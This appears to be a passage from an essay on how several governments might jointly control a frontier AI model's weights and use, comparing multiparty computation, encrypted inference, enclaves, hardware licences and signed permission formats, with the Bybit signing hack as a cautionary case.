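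Most of this research assumes that every party is semi-honest, meaning that it follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. This is a poor assumption about a government that wants to escape a treaty. In the example, Japan could add 1 to its final share, which would turn the 8 into a 9, and Canada could not detect it. A government could use such errors to sabotage the model, and in some protocols carefully chosen errors also leak secrets. Protocols with malicious security detect the cheating, usually by attaching secret check values to the shares or having several parties repeat each other's work.

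Security also depends on how many governments collude. With additive shares, all but one of the governments could pool their shares and still learn nothing about the weights. Faster protocols often assume an honest majority. In the common three-server design, each server holds two of the three shares, so any two servers together can reconstruct every secret-shared value.

An honest majority would be an awkward assumption for MacAskill's nine founders. The governments could multiply directly on Shamir shares, but multiplying two curves nearly doubles the number of points needed to pin down the result. A six-of-nine rule would need eleven points, more than the nine governments hold, while a five-of-nine rule would need nine. Direct multiplication would therefore require a rule that lets any five founders recover the weights, and the Five Eyes countries could do so on their own. Random numbers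 prepared in advance, as in the example, avoid this limit, but producing them without a dealer then becomes the resource-intensive part.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Private Inference Based on Helper-Assisted Malicious Security Dishonest Majority MPC*, call the semi-honest and honest-majority assumptions "overly idealistic" and describe protocols that stay secure when a majority of parties cheat as inefficient. They propose adding a helper to make such protocols faster, but the founders would have to find one they all accept.

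Maliciously secure systems, which tolerate parties that cheat, are getting faster. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-server system that tolerates one cheating server and runs BERT and GPT-2, two older models with little more than 100 million weights each. *SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports speeds up to 18.9 times those of earlier maliciously secure systems, with up to 103 times less traffic. Traffic in SMASH grows in proportion to the number of parties rather than its square, so going from three governments to nine would triple it instead of multiplying it by nine. These gains are relative to very slow systems and do not show that a large model runs at a useful speed.

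### What researchers have measured

The usual test model is the version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. Each pass through the model produces one new token. *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference* (Zhao and Fang, 2026) reports that CrypTen, a framework from 2021, needs about 170 seconds for a single pass over 64 tokens. An ordinary computer needs less than one second. With a 512-token prompt, CrypTen took 429 seconds and sent 702 gigabytes.

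*Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) used function secret sharing to cut the time to 23 seconds for 128 tokens, still about 73 times slower than normal, with two machines on a fast local network. Over a simulated long-distance connection, the same pass took 5.7 minutes.

The fast result depends on putting the machines next to each other. If Canada's and Japan's shares both sat in one American building, the host state could seize both and add them to recover the weights. Governments that wanted protection from the host would have to keep the machines in different countries and accept the slower figure. Mosformer needs 5,278 rounds of messages for one pass through a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Light in optical fibre takes about 50 milliseconds from Ottawa to Tokyo, so waiting for messages would take more than four minutes, even with a good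 connection and fast computers.

Zhao and Fang's own method halves CrypTen's time. They noticed that a few extreme values inside the model force the protocols to handle a very wide range of numbers, and they confined those values to a few tokens placed before the prompt. All the figures in this table exclude the preparation of random numbers and keys.

| System and model | Parties | Network | Time for one pass | Traffic | Who can read the weights |
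|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrypTen, Llama 2 7B, 512 tokens | Two semi-honest, plus dealer | 10 GB/s link | 429 s | 702 GB | Model's provider |
| SIGMA, Llama 2 7B, 128 tokens | Two semi-honest, plus dealer | Local, 9.4 Gbit/s | 23 s | 12 GB | Model's provider |
| SIGMA, Llama 2 13B, 128 tokens | Two semi-honest, plus dealer | Local, 9.4 Gbit/s | 38 s | 19 GB | Model's provider |
| SIGMA, Llama 2 7B, 128 tokens | Two semi-honest, plus dealer | Long-distance, 305 Mbit/s | 5.7 min | 12 GB | Model's provider |
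| Zhao and Fang, Llama 2 7B, 512 tokens | Two semi-honest, plus dealer | 10 GB/s link | 194 s | 261 GB | Model's provider |
| Zhao and Fang, Mixtral 8x7B, 512 tokens | Two semi-honest, plus dealer | 10 GB/s link | 668 s | 984 GB | Model's provider |
| Mosformer, small transformer | Three, one may cheat | Local, 1 Gbit/s | 18 s | 1.5 GB | No single server |

To prepare for one pass through the 7B model, SIGMA's dealer has to deliver 255 gigabytes of single-use keys. That takes under four minutes on the local network, but would take nearly two hours over the long-distance link.

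*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey, describes a field still far from everyday use. Most evaluations use models no larger than BERT. PUMA, the first system to run a 7-billion-weight model, took about five minutes per token with three semi-honest parties.

### Most of these systems protect the wrong secret

Almost all of this work is designed for a company that owns the model and a customer who has a private prompt, where neither wants to show the other its secret. The company still holds the weights in plaintext, as the last column of the table shows, so the other founders would gain nothing if the United States took the company's role.

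The most impressive recent speeds come from protocols that don't hide the weights. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) is 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA and runs a model with 70 billion weights. It works even if its two servers cheat, as long as they don't collude, but the weights are public and it hides only the customer's questions. *Maverick* (2026) reaches 400 billion weights when the customer only wants proof that the server ran the right model. Its privacy mode protects the prompt. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) improves on SIGMA by 24% to 50% and treats the weights as public unless stated otherwise.

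Ma and colleagues note that their method also works when the parties hold the weights as shares. Since the calculation already keeps the values passed between layers in shares, sharing the weights too should add little to the running time when the nonlinear steps take up most of it. SIGMA's times are therefore a fair guide to what two governments would face, provided they trusted the dealer and trusted each other to follow the protocol.

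Nine governments would probably want to hide the weights but show each other the prompt. If every government could read an instruction before contributing to the calculation, MPC would enforce joint approval of both deploying and instructing the model, which no split decryption key can do. Showing the prompt would save little time, because everything calculated after a secret weight is used has to stay hidden.

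### What a frontier model would cost

The largest model run with hidden weights in the measurements above was Mixtral 8x7B, which has about 47 billion weights. A trillion-weight model would be more than 20 times as large, so any figure for it is an extrapolation.

SIGMA's two results suggest that running time grows more slowly than the number of weights. Llama 2 13B has 1.86 times as many weights as the 7B model but took only 1.63 times as long, close to the 1.57-fold increase in activation steps. Activation steps grow in proportion to a layer's width, while weights grow with the square of the width. If that pattern held, a trillion-weight model would take about 12 times as long as the 7B model, or nearly five minutes for 128 tokens on a local network and over an hour between continents. If the time instead grew in proportion to the weights, the local run would take about 55 minutes.

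A hundred-word prompt is also very short. SIGMA took 14 times as long to run GPT-2 on 1,024 tokens as on 128, for eight times as much text. Later tokens take less time than the first because the model can reuse its work on the prompt. But even at 30 seconds per token, a 1,000-token answer would take more than eight hours, and an AI agent that wrote a million tokens during a task would need almost a year.

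Fine-tuning takes even longer, since every training example needs a forward pass and a slower backward pass to work out the corrections. If the two together take three times as long as a forward pass alone, then at the optimistic five minutes per forward pass, 10,000 short examples would take more than three months on one set of machines. The founders may not mind, because a government can't quietly fine-tune a model when its partners' computers have to work on it for three months.

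Rathee and colleagues offer a faster option for groups that start from a public model. Multiplying a share by a public number takes no communication, so they keep most of the model public and make secret only the last layers or a small set of added weights. Their models run 3.6 to 11.3 times faster under MPC than ones fine-tuned in the ordinary way. For the founders, this would protect only the improvements, because each government would still have the public model and could fine-tune its own version.

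### Computing on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption, which calculates on numbers that stay encrypted, would let one data centre run the whole model on its own. The founders' key generation used a simple version of this, in which multiplying three disguised numbers gave the disguised form of the sum of the originals. Running a model requires both addition and multiplication. Early schemes allowed only one of the two (Jandali, Zhang and colleagues, *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications*, 2025), and schemes that allow any number of both have existed only since 2009.

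The founders could encrypt the weights under a jointly held key and give the encrypted file to the host state. The American data centre would run the model without being able to read it, and six governments would combine their key shares to decrypt each answer. The governments would exchange messages only for this last step, so the distance between them would add little delay.

In *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (2026), eight high-end gaming graphics cards ran Llama 2 7B on prompts of up to 4,096 tokens, with only the last 128 tokens encrypted. They took 85 seconds to process the prompt and 33 seconds to generate each token of the answer. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026), the server holds the weights in plaintext. Multiplying two encrypted numbers takes far more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted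 one, so a model with encrypted weights would run more slowly than either system.

A jointly held key has another weakness. The governments cannot tell what an encrypted number contains before they decrypt it, so a dishonest host could send them a block of the encrypted weights and present it as the model's answer. Before decrypting each result, they would need proof that it came from the agreed calculation, or would have to repeat the calculation themselves.

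The cryptography may also become less secure over time. These schemes typically use structured lattices with degrees in the tens of thousands, so Anthropic's quantum attack is more relevant to them than to ML-DSA. The attack does not necessarily threaten them in practice, but the founders would want cryptographers to examine the schemes closely before relying on them for decades.

### Splitting the layers and retraining what is missing

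In plain model splitting, each government holds some of the layers in readable form. This adds almost no overhead, because generating each token takes only a few messages between countries, but a government might retrain the layers it lacks.

Martic and colleagues measured how much training an attacker would need to replace a missing part of a model. They trained a model, replaced one of its parts with random numbers, and retrained it on the original data until it performed as well as before. They expressed the retraining as a fraction of the original training, so if the original took 100,000 steps and the retraining took 40,000, the result would be 40%.

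The two image-recognition networks, AlexNet and ResNet50, both needed about 40% of the original training to recover fully. For a model that cost a billion dollars to train, that would be $400 million. But a thief may be content with a slightly worse model, and lower levels of performance often came back much faster. ResNet50 was especially easy to repair partially. Like modern language models, it has skip connections, which carry information past each layer, so no single layer holds everything the later ones need.

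Holding back more weights did not help much either. Making AlexNet's layers 50% wider or 50% narrower changed the total number of weights about tenfold, but made no significant difference to how hard the model was to repair. The type and position of the missing layer mattered more. In one game-playing system, the early layers were harder to replace than the late ones.

Systems that learned by trial and error, on Atari games and in a simulated 3D world, were harder to repair than the image networks. Removing a layer made them perform too badly to generate useful experience to learn from. One system became much easier to repair when the researchers gave it the experience recorded during its original training. In a joint project, several founders would presumably have the training data.

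These figures are upper limits on the difficulty. The researchers tried four ways of retraining and expected that much faster ones exist. They also did not test an attacker who had seen the numbers passing between the parties. If Alice holds the layers before and after Bob's, she sees the inputs and outputs of his part whenever the model is used normally, and she can train a replacement to imitate it. That should take much less compute than repeating 40% of the training.

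Splitting also works badly with a six-of-nine rule. The founders would have to cut the model into 126 pieces and give each piece to four governments so that any six could run it but every group of five would be missing a piece. Each government would then hold 44% of the model in plaintext, and any five that colluded would lack only one piece, less than 1% of the weights.

*SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) has since provided a formal security framework for splitting a model's calculation between a trusted machine and an untrusted one. This suits a company that wants to run its model partly on a customer's device, but the nine founders have no machine that they all trust.

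### What governments could run today

MPC is already practical for small models and for larger models that are queried rarely. SIGMA runs BERT-large, with 330 million weights, in 4.4 seconds on a local network and about two minutes over a long-distance connection. Two governments could use a model of that size to classify documents without either one holding all of its weights. They could also put 1,000 short yes-or-no questions to a jointly held 7-billion-weight model, perhaps as a yearly safety test. At 5.7 minutes per question, the test would take four days and consume about 255 terabytes of keys.

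These examples assume a trusted dealer and semi-honest governments. In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* called for a proof of concept of shared governance through MPC or homomorphic encryption, and the newer systems serve companies and customers rather than shared governance. To use a frontier model for everyday work, the founders would have to let readable weights exist somewhere. Secure enclaves run much faster than MPC or homomorphic encryption, but they would hold the readable weights inside a chip.

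## Chips that refuse to run without signed permission

Secure enclaves, which shield a running model even from the machine's owner, are already on sale. Intel and AMD build them into their server processors, and Nvidia's H100 was the first AI chip to have one. Cloud companies offer them to customers who want to rent a machine without having to trust the company that owns it.

For the nine founders, the host state controls the site where the machines run, and it has more time and money than a dishonest cloud company. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals* that reading the data inside an enclave would require the company running the machine and the company that made the chip to collude.

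### One launch, step by step

Suppose the founders have encrypted the weights, split the key under a six-of-nine rule and stored the encrypted file in an American data centre. They also have to agree on the program that will load and run the model. Anyone should be able to rebuild this program from published source code and get the same file, bit for bit. Canada and Japan can then each build it themselves, hash the result and get the same fingerprint.

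On launch day, the American staff start the program in an enclave. The machine hashes each layer of software before running it, from the firmware through the operating system to the program itself. The enclave also generates a new pair of keys, and the private key never leaves the enclave.

Each government runs a server of its own. Canada's server sends the enclave a random number, and the enclave returns an attestation, which is a signed report containing that number, the hashes and the fresh public key. The signing key derives from secrets that the manufacturer burned into the chip. Canada's server now has four things to check:

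- The manufacturer's certificate shows that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.
- The random number shows that the report is new and not a recording of an old one.
- The hashes match the ones Canada worked out at home.
- The chip's firmware is no older than the oldest version Canada accepts, since old versions may have known holes.

If everything matches, Canada's server encrypts its key share with the enclave's fresh public key and sends it. The American staff can watch the share arrive but can't read it. Once six shares have arrived, the program combines them, recovers the 32-byte key and decrypts the weights in protected memory. The processor encrypts everything it writes to its main memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave stops, so a technician who pulled out the memory modules couldn't read the data on them. The AI chip that will run the model has its own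 enclave, which the program checks in the same way before passing on the weights.

The governments also sign a permission to run this model in this data centre until 1 March. If no new permission has arrived by then, the program wipes the key and the weights and stops. To start again, the host has to ask six governments for their shares.

Nobody has built this whole sequence for governments, although cloud companies already sell most of the parts. The program may well be the weakest part, because an enclave will run a bad program and still produce a valid attestation. If the program allowed remote login, an administrator could change it after the governments had checked it. If it could send messages freely, it could copy the weights to another country. Trask and colleagues therefore start from an operating system with the keyboard, screen and remote login disabled. The founders would still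 need people who could read all the remaining code.

### Why the permission has to run out

MacAskill's plan gives every founder access to kill switches for the data centres. If such a switch works by sending a stop command, the host can defeat it by unplugging the network cable. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, argue that an expiring license is the only reliable remote off-switch, because a chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip. If the license expired on 1 March and the host cut its data centre off from the network in February, the chips would not receive a renewal and the model would stop on 1 March.

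The length of each permission determines how long a host can keep running the model after its partners withdraw their consent. *Part II* of the same series (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) uses three months as an example. That is a long time for a rogue government to control a frontier model, and a week seems more sensible. But six governments would then have to sign every week, and any long breakdown in communications would stop the model for everybody. The data centre does not need an internet connection, because the permissions are small files that can travel by any route. They could arrive on a storage device carried by courier or through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction.

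An expiry date also needs a trustworthy clock, because a host that could turn the clock back could keep a permission from ever expiring. Petrie and Aarne propose putting a secure clock in the protected hardware or having the chip count its own working cycles. With cycle counting, an owner could leave chips idle while collecting permissions and save up the running time for later. Petrie and Aarne suggest that usage reports might reduce that risk.

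### What enclaves on AI chips can do now

Trask and colleagues cite Nvidia's figure of under 5% for the slowdown on an H100, which is negligible compared with the overhead of computing on secret shares.

Large models are difficult to run this way because they don't fit on one chip. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a trillion weights at one byte each would need at least 13 H100s. The weights and intermediate results would have to travel between chips, and the connections would need the same protection as the chips. According to Petrie and colleagues, Nvidia's confidential computing did not yet support jobs spread over several AI chips in April 2025, but the company had suggested that the next generation would. The newest published trial, from 2026, used a single H100, and Trask and colleagues list large clusters as the next milestone.

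Encrypting the links between chips should take only a small share of their computing capacity. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an H100 exchanges up to 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips and that encryption takes about 75 simple operations per byte. The chip can do 1.98 quadrillion such operations a second, so encrypting all that traffic would use about 3% of its capacity. Encrypting everything that moves between the chip and its own memory would use about 11%. Dedicated circuits could reduce both figures.

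An enclave restricts access to the model but not use of the chip, so the host can run any other software on the same machine without anyone's permission. If the host ever obtained a readable copy of the weights, it could run those too.

### Two trials with two key holders each

In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic tested joint approval in an enclave, using software from the non-profit OpenMined. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how Anthropic supplied the model and the institute supplied biology questions. Each side published a fake version of its own asset, so that a researcher could write the test code without seeing the real assets. Both sides then reviewed the code, checked the enclave and signed their approval. The enclave ran on a Microsoft cloud server with an H100. It received the assets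 over encrypted channels, ran the code and released the result to the researcher.

Two friendly organisations took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to complete the whole process for a five-question test, with everyone on one call. Computation took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and most of the time went to people agreeing on the test. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) gives a looser figure of under two hours for running the evaluation.

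OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 trial missed the central milestone because neither side had anything confidential to protect. The model was GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and the questions were also public.

Google DeepMind reached this point two years later, in August 2026, when *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outside evaluators had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model, without showing Google their questions or seeing the model's weights. AVERI, an institute that audits AI systems, used reserved questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private set. Again, the enclave ran code only after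 both parties had approved it.

This is the closest anyone has come to running joint control on a commercially valuable model, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge its shortcuts. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only open-source components would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of it. Outsiders could not fully rebuild the enclave's operating system, because each build needs private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Google therefore owned the model, ran the building and controlled the attestation, which is uncomfortably close to the position of the United States in MacAskill's plan.

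Google also had the weights before, during and after the test, so it could run Gemini wherever it liked. The joint approval covered only one use of one copy. The nine founders would need an enclave to hold the only readable copy, and neither trial attempted that.

### A checking processor in a sealed box

Petrie and colleagues propose locking the chip as well. In their flexHEG design, a tamper-proof enclosure holds each AI chip and a guarantee processor, a small computer between the chip and the outside world. All data and instructions pass through this processor or are accessible to it, and it can block them. It can also encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure so that only chosen devices can read it.

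This lets the founders combine two controls. The weights would never leave the approved chips in readable form, and the guarantee processor would require an operating license, which is a signed permission that expires. The license could be required for a large training run, for running a particular model or for any work at all. Petrie and colleagues mention licenses that all or most of a group of governments have to sign, which is k-of-n authorization in hardware. The governments could also change the rules later by signing an update.

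To form a cluster, each guarantee processor makes a random key for its outgoing traffic. It encrypts a copy of the key for each device on an approved list and sends out the copies. Devices that aren't on the list can't decrypt the traffic. A company that ran a thousand approved chips could not secretly add a thousand more, and a stolen chip would be useless to the cluster.

The enclosure must detect when someone opens it. Petrie and Aarne describe a mesh of fine conductors in its walls, whose electrical properties change if someone drills through, and a battery that keeps the sensors working when the power is off. If the sensors detected an intrusion, the system would erase the secrets and, in stricter versions, destroy the chip. Ways to destroy it include a surge from a charged capacitor, many microscopic one-way switches that ruin the circuitry, and a film of reactive material that burns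 the surface.

Sealing a box around an AI chip is difficult because the chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to flow through the walls. Small enclosures protect better but have to be redesigned for each type of chip. Enclosures around a whole rack are easier to build, but someone has to open them whenever a part fails.

Petrie and Aarne judge that nation-state attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but they can't say what doing so would cost per device. When they wrote, only four products held the highest US rating for this kind of protection, and all four were small security processors. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a workshop that included hardware security researchers, also lists resistance to well-resourced attackers, potentially including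 states, as an open problem.

Petrie and Aarne think an outside effort costing $10 million to $100 million could produce a working version, and that it could be ready in two to four years if it fitted easily onto existing machines. They prefer replacing the network card, which already sits on the path between servers and comes from several manufacturers. Building the guarantee processor into new AI chips would be more secure but slower. They estimate one to four years for design and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace old ones in frontier work, or up to about eight years in all. In April 2025 they aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks very unlikely. The one prototype they mention measures a chip's power consumption.

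### Ten thousand small locks

A single guarantee processor gives attackers a single target. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, instead proposes spreading thousands of tiny security blocks across the AI chip itself. Each block performs a small operation that the chip needs, such as sending a packet of data left or right, and stops when its permission runs out.

Each time the chip powers on, every block starts with an allowance of zero. The block generates a random number and sends it out of the chip. The license authority signs a license for that number and sends it back. The block checks the license against a public key fixed in its circuitry and, if the signature is valid, raises its allowance by a set amount. Every operation then uses one unit. Because each random number is new, an old license cannot be reused.

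Circuits that check signatures would use only a small share of a chip's transistors. A compact circuit for checking ECDSA signatures, a common elliptic-curve type, needs about 9,000 logic gates, or just under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of these circuits would use about 400 million transistors, 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

Disabling one block in Petrie's design gains an attacker almost nothing, because the remaining blocks still spoil the calculation. The attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the working circuits packed around them. This largely reverses the usual advantage of attackers, who need to succeed only once. The design should therefore stop the main opponent Petrie imagines, a covert private group with a billion dollars that wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips. The nine founders, however, have to worry about a government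 that openly unlocks chips in its possession, which Petrie treats as a harder, more ambitious case.

Petrie published the design more than a year before the NSA's warning about elliptic curves, but it guards against such surprises by mixing several kinds of block, including one without any cryptography. That block contains 10,000 secret random bits, shared with the license authority, and requires 50 of them, chosen at random, for each license. After five years and about 100 licenses, an eavesdropper would know at most half the bits and would have to guess about 25 in each request, with a one in 33 million chance of success. With a one-second delay per attempt, trying every combination would take about a year.

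The blocks do not detect what the chip is computing, so a licensed chip will run a stolen or fine-tuned model as well as it runs the approved one. Petrie leaves licenses for particular models and approval by several parties to future work. Joint approval looks like the easier of the two, because a threshold signature would pass a block's check like any other signature and the chip would not need to change.

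| | Commercial enclaves | flexHEG | Embedded security blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs permission | Getting the key to the weights | Using the weights, the chip or both | Using the chip |
| What happens to a stolen readable copy | Any chip can run it | Equipped chips can refuse to run it | Licensed chips run it |
| Overhead | Under 5% of speed on one H100 | Design goal of a 1–2% rise in cost | About 0.5% of the transistors |
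| Stage | On sale | Design, with partial prototypes | Design on paper |

Ansari's April 2026 survey found no prototype of multiparty control over training runs. Among the parts such control would need, it rates flexHEG, hardware off-switches and enclaves strong enough for treaties as "requires R&D", meaning plausible but without a working prototype. Ordinary licenses that build on the enclaves companies already sell rank one step higher, as "near-term". The later Gemini trial doesn't overturn these ratings, because it ran a finished model with a cooperative partner. For hardware licensing, Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop it, and that it would take another four years to reach enough of the world's chips.

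### The key holder missing from the list

In the launch described above, Canada's server relied entirely on a report signed by a chip for its information about the American machine. It trusted the report because the manufacturer had certified the chip's key. If somebody at the manufacturer certified a key that didn't belong to a chip, an ordinary computer could use it to produce an attestation that passed verification. The founders' servers would then release their shares to that computer, and whoever ran it could read the weights.

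The manufacturer is therefore, in effect, a key holder that no treaty lists. It can't start a launch by itself, since six governments still have to release their shares. But it can use any launch they approve to steal the model if the host cooperates and passes the forged report to the others. After the first approved launch, the host and the manufacturer together therefore have the same access as any six founders, although the formal access structure lists only the founders.

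The 2024 trial relied on chips from AMD and Nvidia, and the 2026 trial on chips from Intel and Nvidia. All three companies are American, so the host state could try to order them to cooperate.

The lowest layers of an enclave are also closed, so nobody outside AMD or Intel can rebuild the security processor's firmware or the main processor's internal code. Trask and colleagues point out that every customer gets the same version, so an operator can't use the code to target one customer. This should satisfy a bank that rents a server, but it is less reassuring to a government whose partner might be willing to weaken the chip for everyone.

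Petrie's embedded blocks avoid part of this problem. The main type stores only a public key, so the factory has no secret to leak and no certificate to forge. The founders would still have to trust that the chip contains the blocks, that every essential circuit passes through them and that no hidden path leads around them.

### What it has cost to break an enclave

Ansari lists several attacks that broke Intel's older SGX enclaves, including Foreshadow in 2018, Plundervolt in 2019 and SGAxe in 2020. Researchers ran them as software on the target machine, and in two of these three cases they extracted keys that an enclave uses to sign its attestations. Intel responded with updates, so Canada's server should refuse a chip with old firmware.

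In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company used physical access to current Intel and AMD servers to record the traffic between processor and memory, with equipment that cost under $1,000. They recovered signing keys from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them forge attestations. The forgeries also undermined the checks on Nvidia's AI chips, because those checks rely on the processor next to the chip. The manufacturers replied that they do not claim their enclaves resist attacks of this kind. Petrie and Aarne had already noted that Nvidia did not claim protection against sophisticated physical tampering.

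That answer is reasonable for a cloud company, which would lose its business if it were caught soldering probes onto customers' machines. But the host state owns the building or can enter it, and may care more about the model than about its reputation. A government with physical access to today's enclaves could get the weights for the price of a laptop if six founders had approved a launch and nobody was watching the server room.

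Somebody therefore has to watch the hardware. Petrie and Aarne suggest seals, cameras and locks of the kind inspectors use for nuclear material, while noting that researchers have defeated some Cold War seals. Ansari argues that governance hardware doesn't need to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is enough for the International Atomic Energy Agency. This seems right for catching a secret training run, which takes months and thousands of chips, but it is a poor standard for guarding weights, because the host could have had the file for a week before an inspector finds the broken seal.

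### Ways to trust a chip less

The founders could replace the manufacturer's certificate with their own lists of the chips' public keys. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every government that monitors chip production should publish its own table of these keys. Anyone can compare the tables, and a key that appears in only one of them is suspect. A forged certificate wouldn't work, because no founder's server would accept a chip missing from its own table. The method requires inspectors in the factory during production, and it doesn't protect against someone who later extracts the key from a listed chip.

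Nvidia will not publish the designs of its AI chips, but the design of a guarantee processor could be published because the processor is simple, does not need to be fast and contains no trade secrets. Governments could study the plans and compare them with scans of finished chips. They could also use chips whose circuits the buyer configures after delivery, so a saboteur in the factory would not know which part to sabotage.

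Another idea is to put three guarantee processors from different manufacturers in each box, give them the same instructions and let the majority decide. The founders could buy one each from the United States, Europe and East Asia, so that if one had a back door, the other two would outvote it. If the founders invited a rival such as China, it could supply one of its own. Petrie and Aarne warn that extra processors may add a risk of sabotage, since one compromised unit might be able to stop a chip from working. A majority rule limits that risk but brings back the danger that two of the three suppliers take orders from the same government.

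Finally, Petrie recommends that inspectors dismantle and image a random sample of finished chips to look for unauthorized changes. Suppose they test one chip in every thousand and a manufacturer has slipped 1,000 altered chips into a large order. Each altered chip has a 99.9% chance of escaping the test. The chance that all 1,000 escape is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the inspectors have about a 63% chance of finding at least one. With 5,000 altered chips, they would almost certainly find one.

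Inspecting a sample of chips is a good defence against a government that wants to train a rival model in secret, because it would need thousands of altered chips. But stealing a trillion-weight model requires altering only the 13 H100s it runs on, and the same inspectors would catch a batch that small about 1.3% of the time. To have an even chance of catching it, they would have to destroy roughly one chip in twenty.

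## What exactly the governments would sign

Even a perfect lock enforces only the text of the permission. If six founders signed the words "run the model in Virginia", the American staff could load a fine-tuned version, write new standing instructions for it, connect it to the internet and keep it running for years, all under a valid signature. The permission therefore has to specify everything that affects what the model does.

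### One permission, written out

Suppose the founders want their model to translate and summarise documents for their ministries for one week. With the hashes shortened, the permission might read like this:

| Field | Entry | What the host could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Hash 9f3c…e1a7 | Load a different model |
| Fine-tuned additions | None | Change the model's behaviour with a small extra file |
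| Program | Hash 41b0…77d2 | Run code that copies the weights out |
| Standing instructions | Hash c7d2…08fe, full text attached | Rewrite the model's orders |
| Tools | Search in the ministries' shared archive, no internet access | Let the model act on outside systems |
| Site | The 512 chips listed in Annex B, Virginia | Use the permission in any data centre |
| Purpose | Translating and summarising documents for the founders' ministries | Deny that a use was off limits |
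| Valid | 3 March to 10 March 2031, 00:00 UTC | Run the model forever |
| Serial number | Random number from the machines' latest request | Use the same permission twice |

Fine-tuned additions need their own row because engineers often store them in a small separate file, which the program combines with the original weights when it runs the model, so the hash of the original weights file would stay the same.

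The serial number matters a great deal when an order authorizes a single act. Without it, the host could shut down a hostile server on a signed order, then a month later send the same order again, when a hospital was using that address. The serial number matters little for a week of translation, since the dates and the list of chips already limit the damage from reuse.

A machine can check every row except the purpose, which is written for people to read. If the logs showed the translation service writing attack code, the partners could point to the purpose the host had agreed to.

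This exactness is tedious, because even correcting a spelling mistake in the standing instructions changes their hash and requires six new signatures. Governments would do better to approve several versions of the text in advance than to sign something vaguer, as they would be tempted to do.

The founders would have to sign twice to permit fine-tuning, because the new model's hash can't be known until training ends. Before the run, they would approve the starting model, the complete set of training examples, the training program with its settings, and a limit on computation. The new model would stay encrypted while they tested it, and they would then sign an ordinary deployment permission with its hash.

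A permission to instruct specifies the exact order. For example, it would allow the model to look for security holes in the listed servers of the Dutch tax office between 09:00 and 17:00 on 5 March, with at most 50 copies running, and to report only to the Dutch government.

### When the screen and the signature disagree

Most of the example permission consists of hashes, which no minister can read. A signer who sees c7d2…08fe on a screen has to trust the software that displays it.

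Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost more than $1.4 billion on 21 February 2025 because its signers trusted a web page. The money was in a cold wallet, which is kept offline, and moving it required at least three signers. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs the theft. The attackers, whom investigators identified as North Korea's Lazarus group, got into the computer of a developer at Safe, the company whose website Bybit used to prepare and approve transfers. They altered the site's code so that it worked normally for everyone except Bybit.

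When a Bybit signer approved a routine transfer, the altered code replaced it with a different transaction, sent that one to the signer's device for signature, and then restored the original details on the page. The next signer therefore saw a routine transfer too. The transaction they signed replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one belonging to the attackers, who could then empty the wallet without the signers' approval.

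The attackers stole none of the signers' keys, and the signatures were genuine. A rule requiring six signers would have failed in the same way if all six had used that page. The signers' devices could have revealed the change, but Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the signers approved the transaction without checking its full details on them. Even a careful signer might have missed the change. Some devices can't display such a transaction in readable form, and on those that can, the sign of the change was a field reading 1 instead of 0, followed by a long string of code. According to Rivas and colleagues, Bybit had knowingly signed a similar-looking transaction that January.

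They recommend a wallet that can do only the few things its owner needs, so that the device can show each request in plain words. They also suggest a separate service that checks every transaction against fixed rules. Both ideas apply here. The founders' permissions should have a few fixed fields and no room for arbitrary code. Each government should also build its own signing software and calculate the hashes itself from the attached texts. Each can even check the model's hash domestically if it is the hash of the encrypted file, since every founder can hold a copy of that file.

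In the worst outcome for the founders, which would resemble the Bybit hack, a government would sign a change to the rules or the list of public keys while believing it was renewing authorization for a week of translation. Such changes should therefore require a separate set of keys, which the signers take out only to make them.

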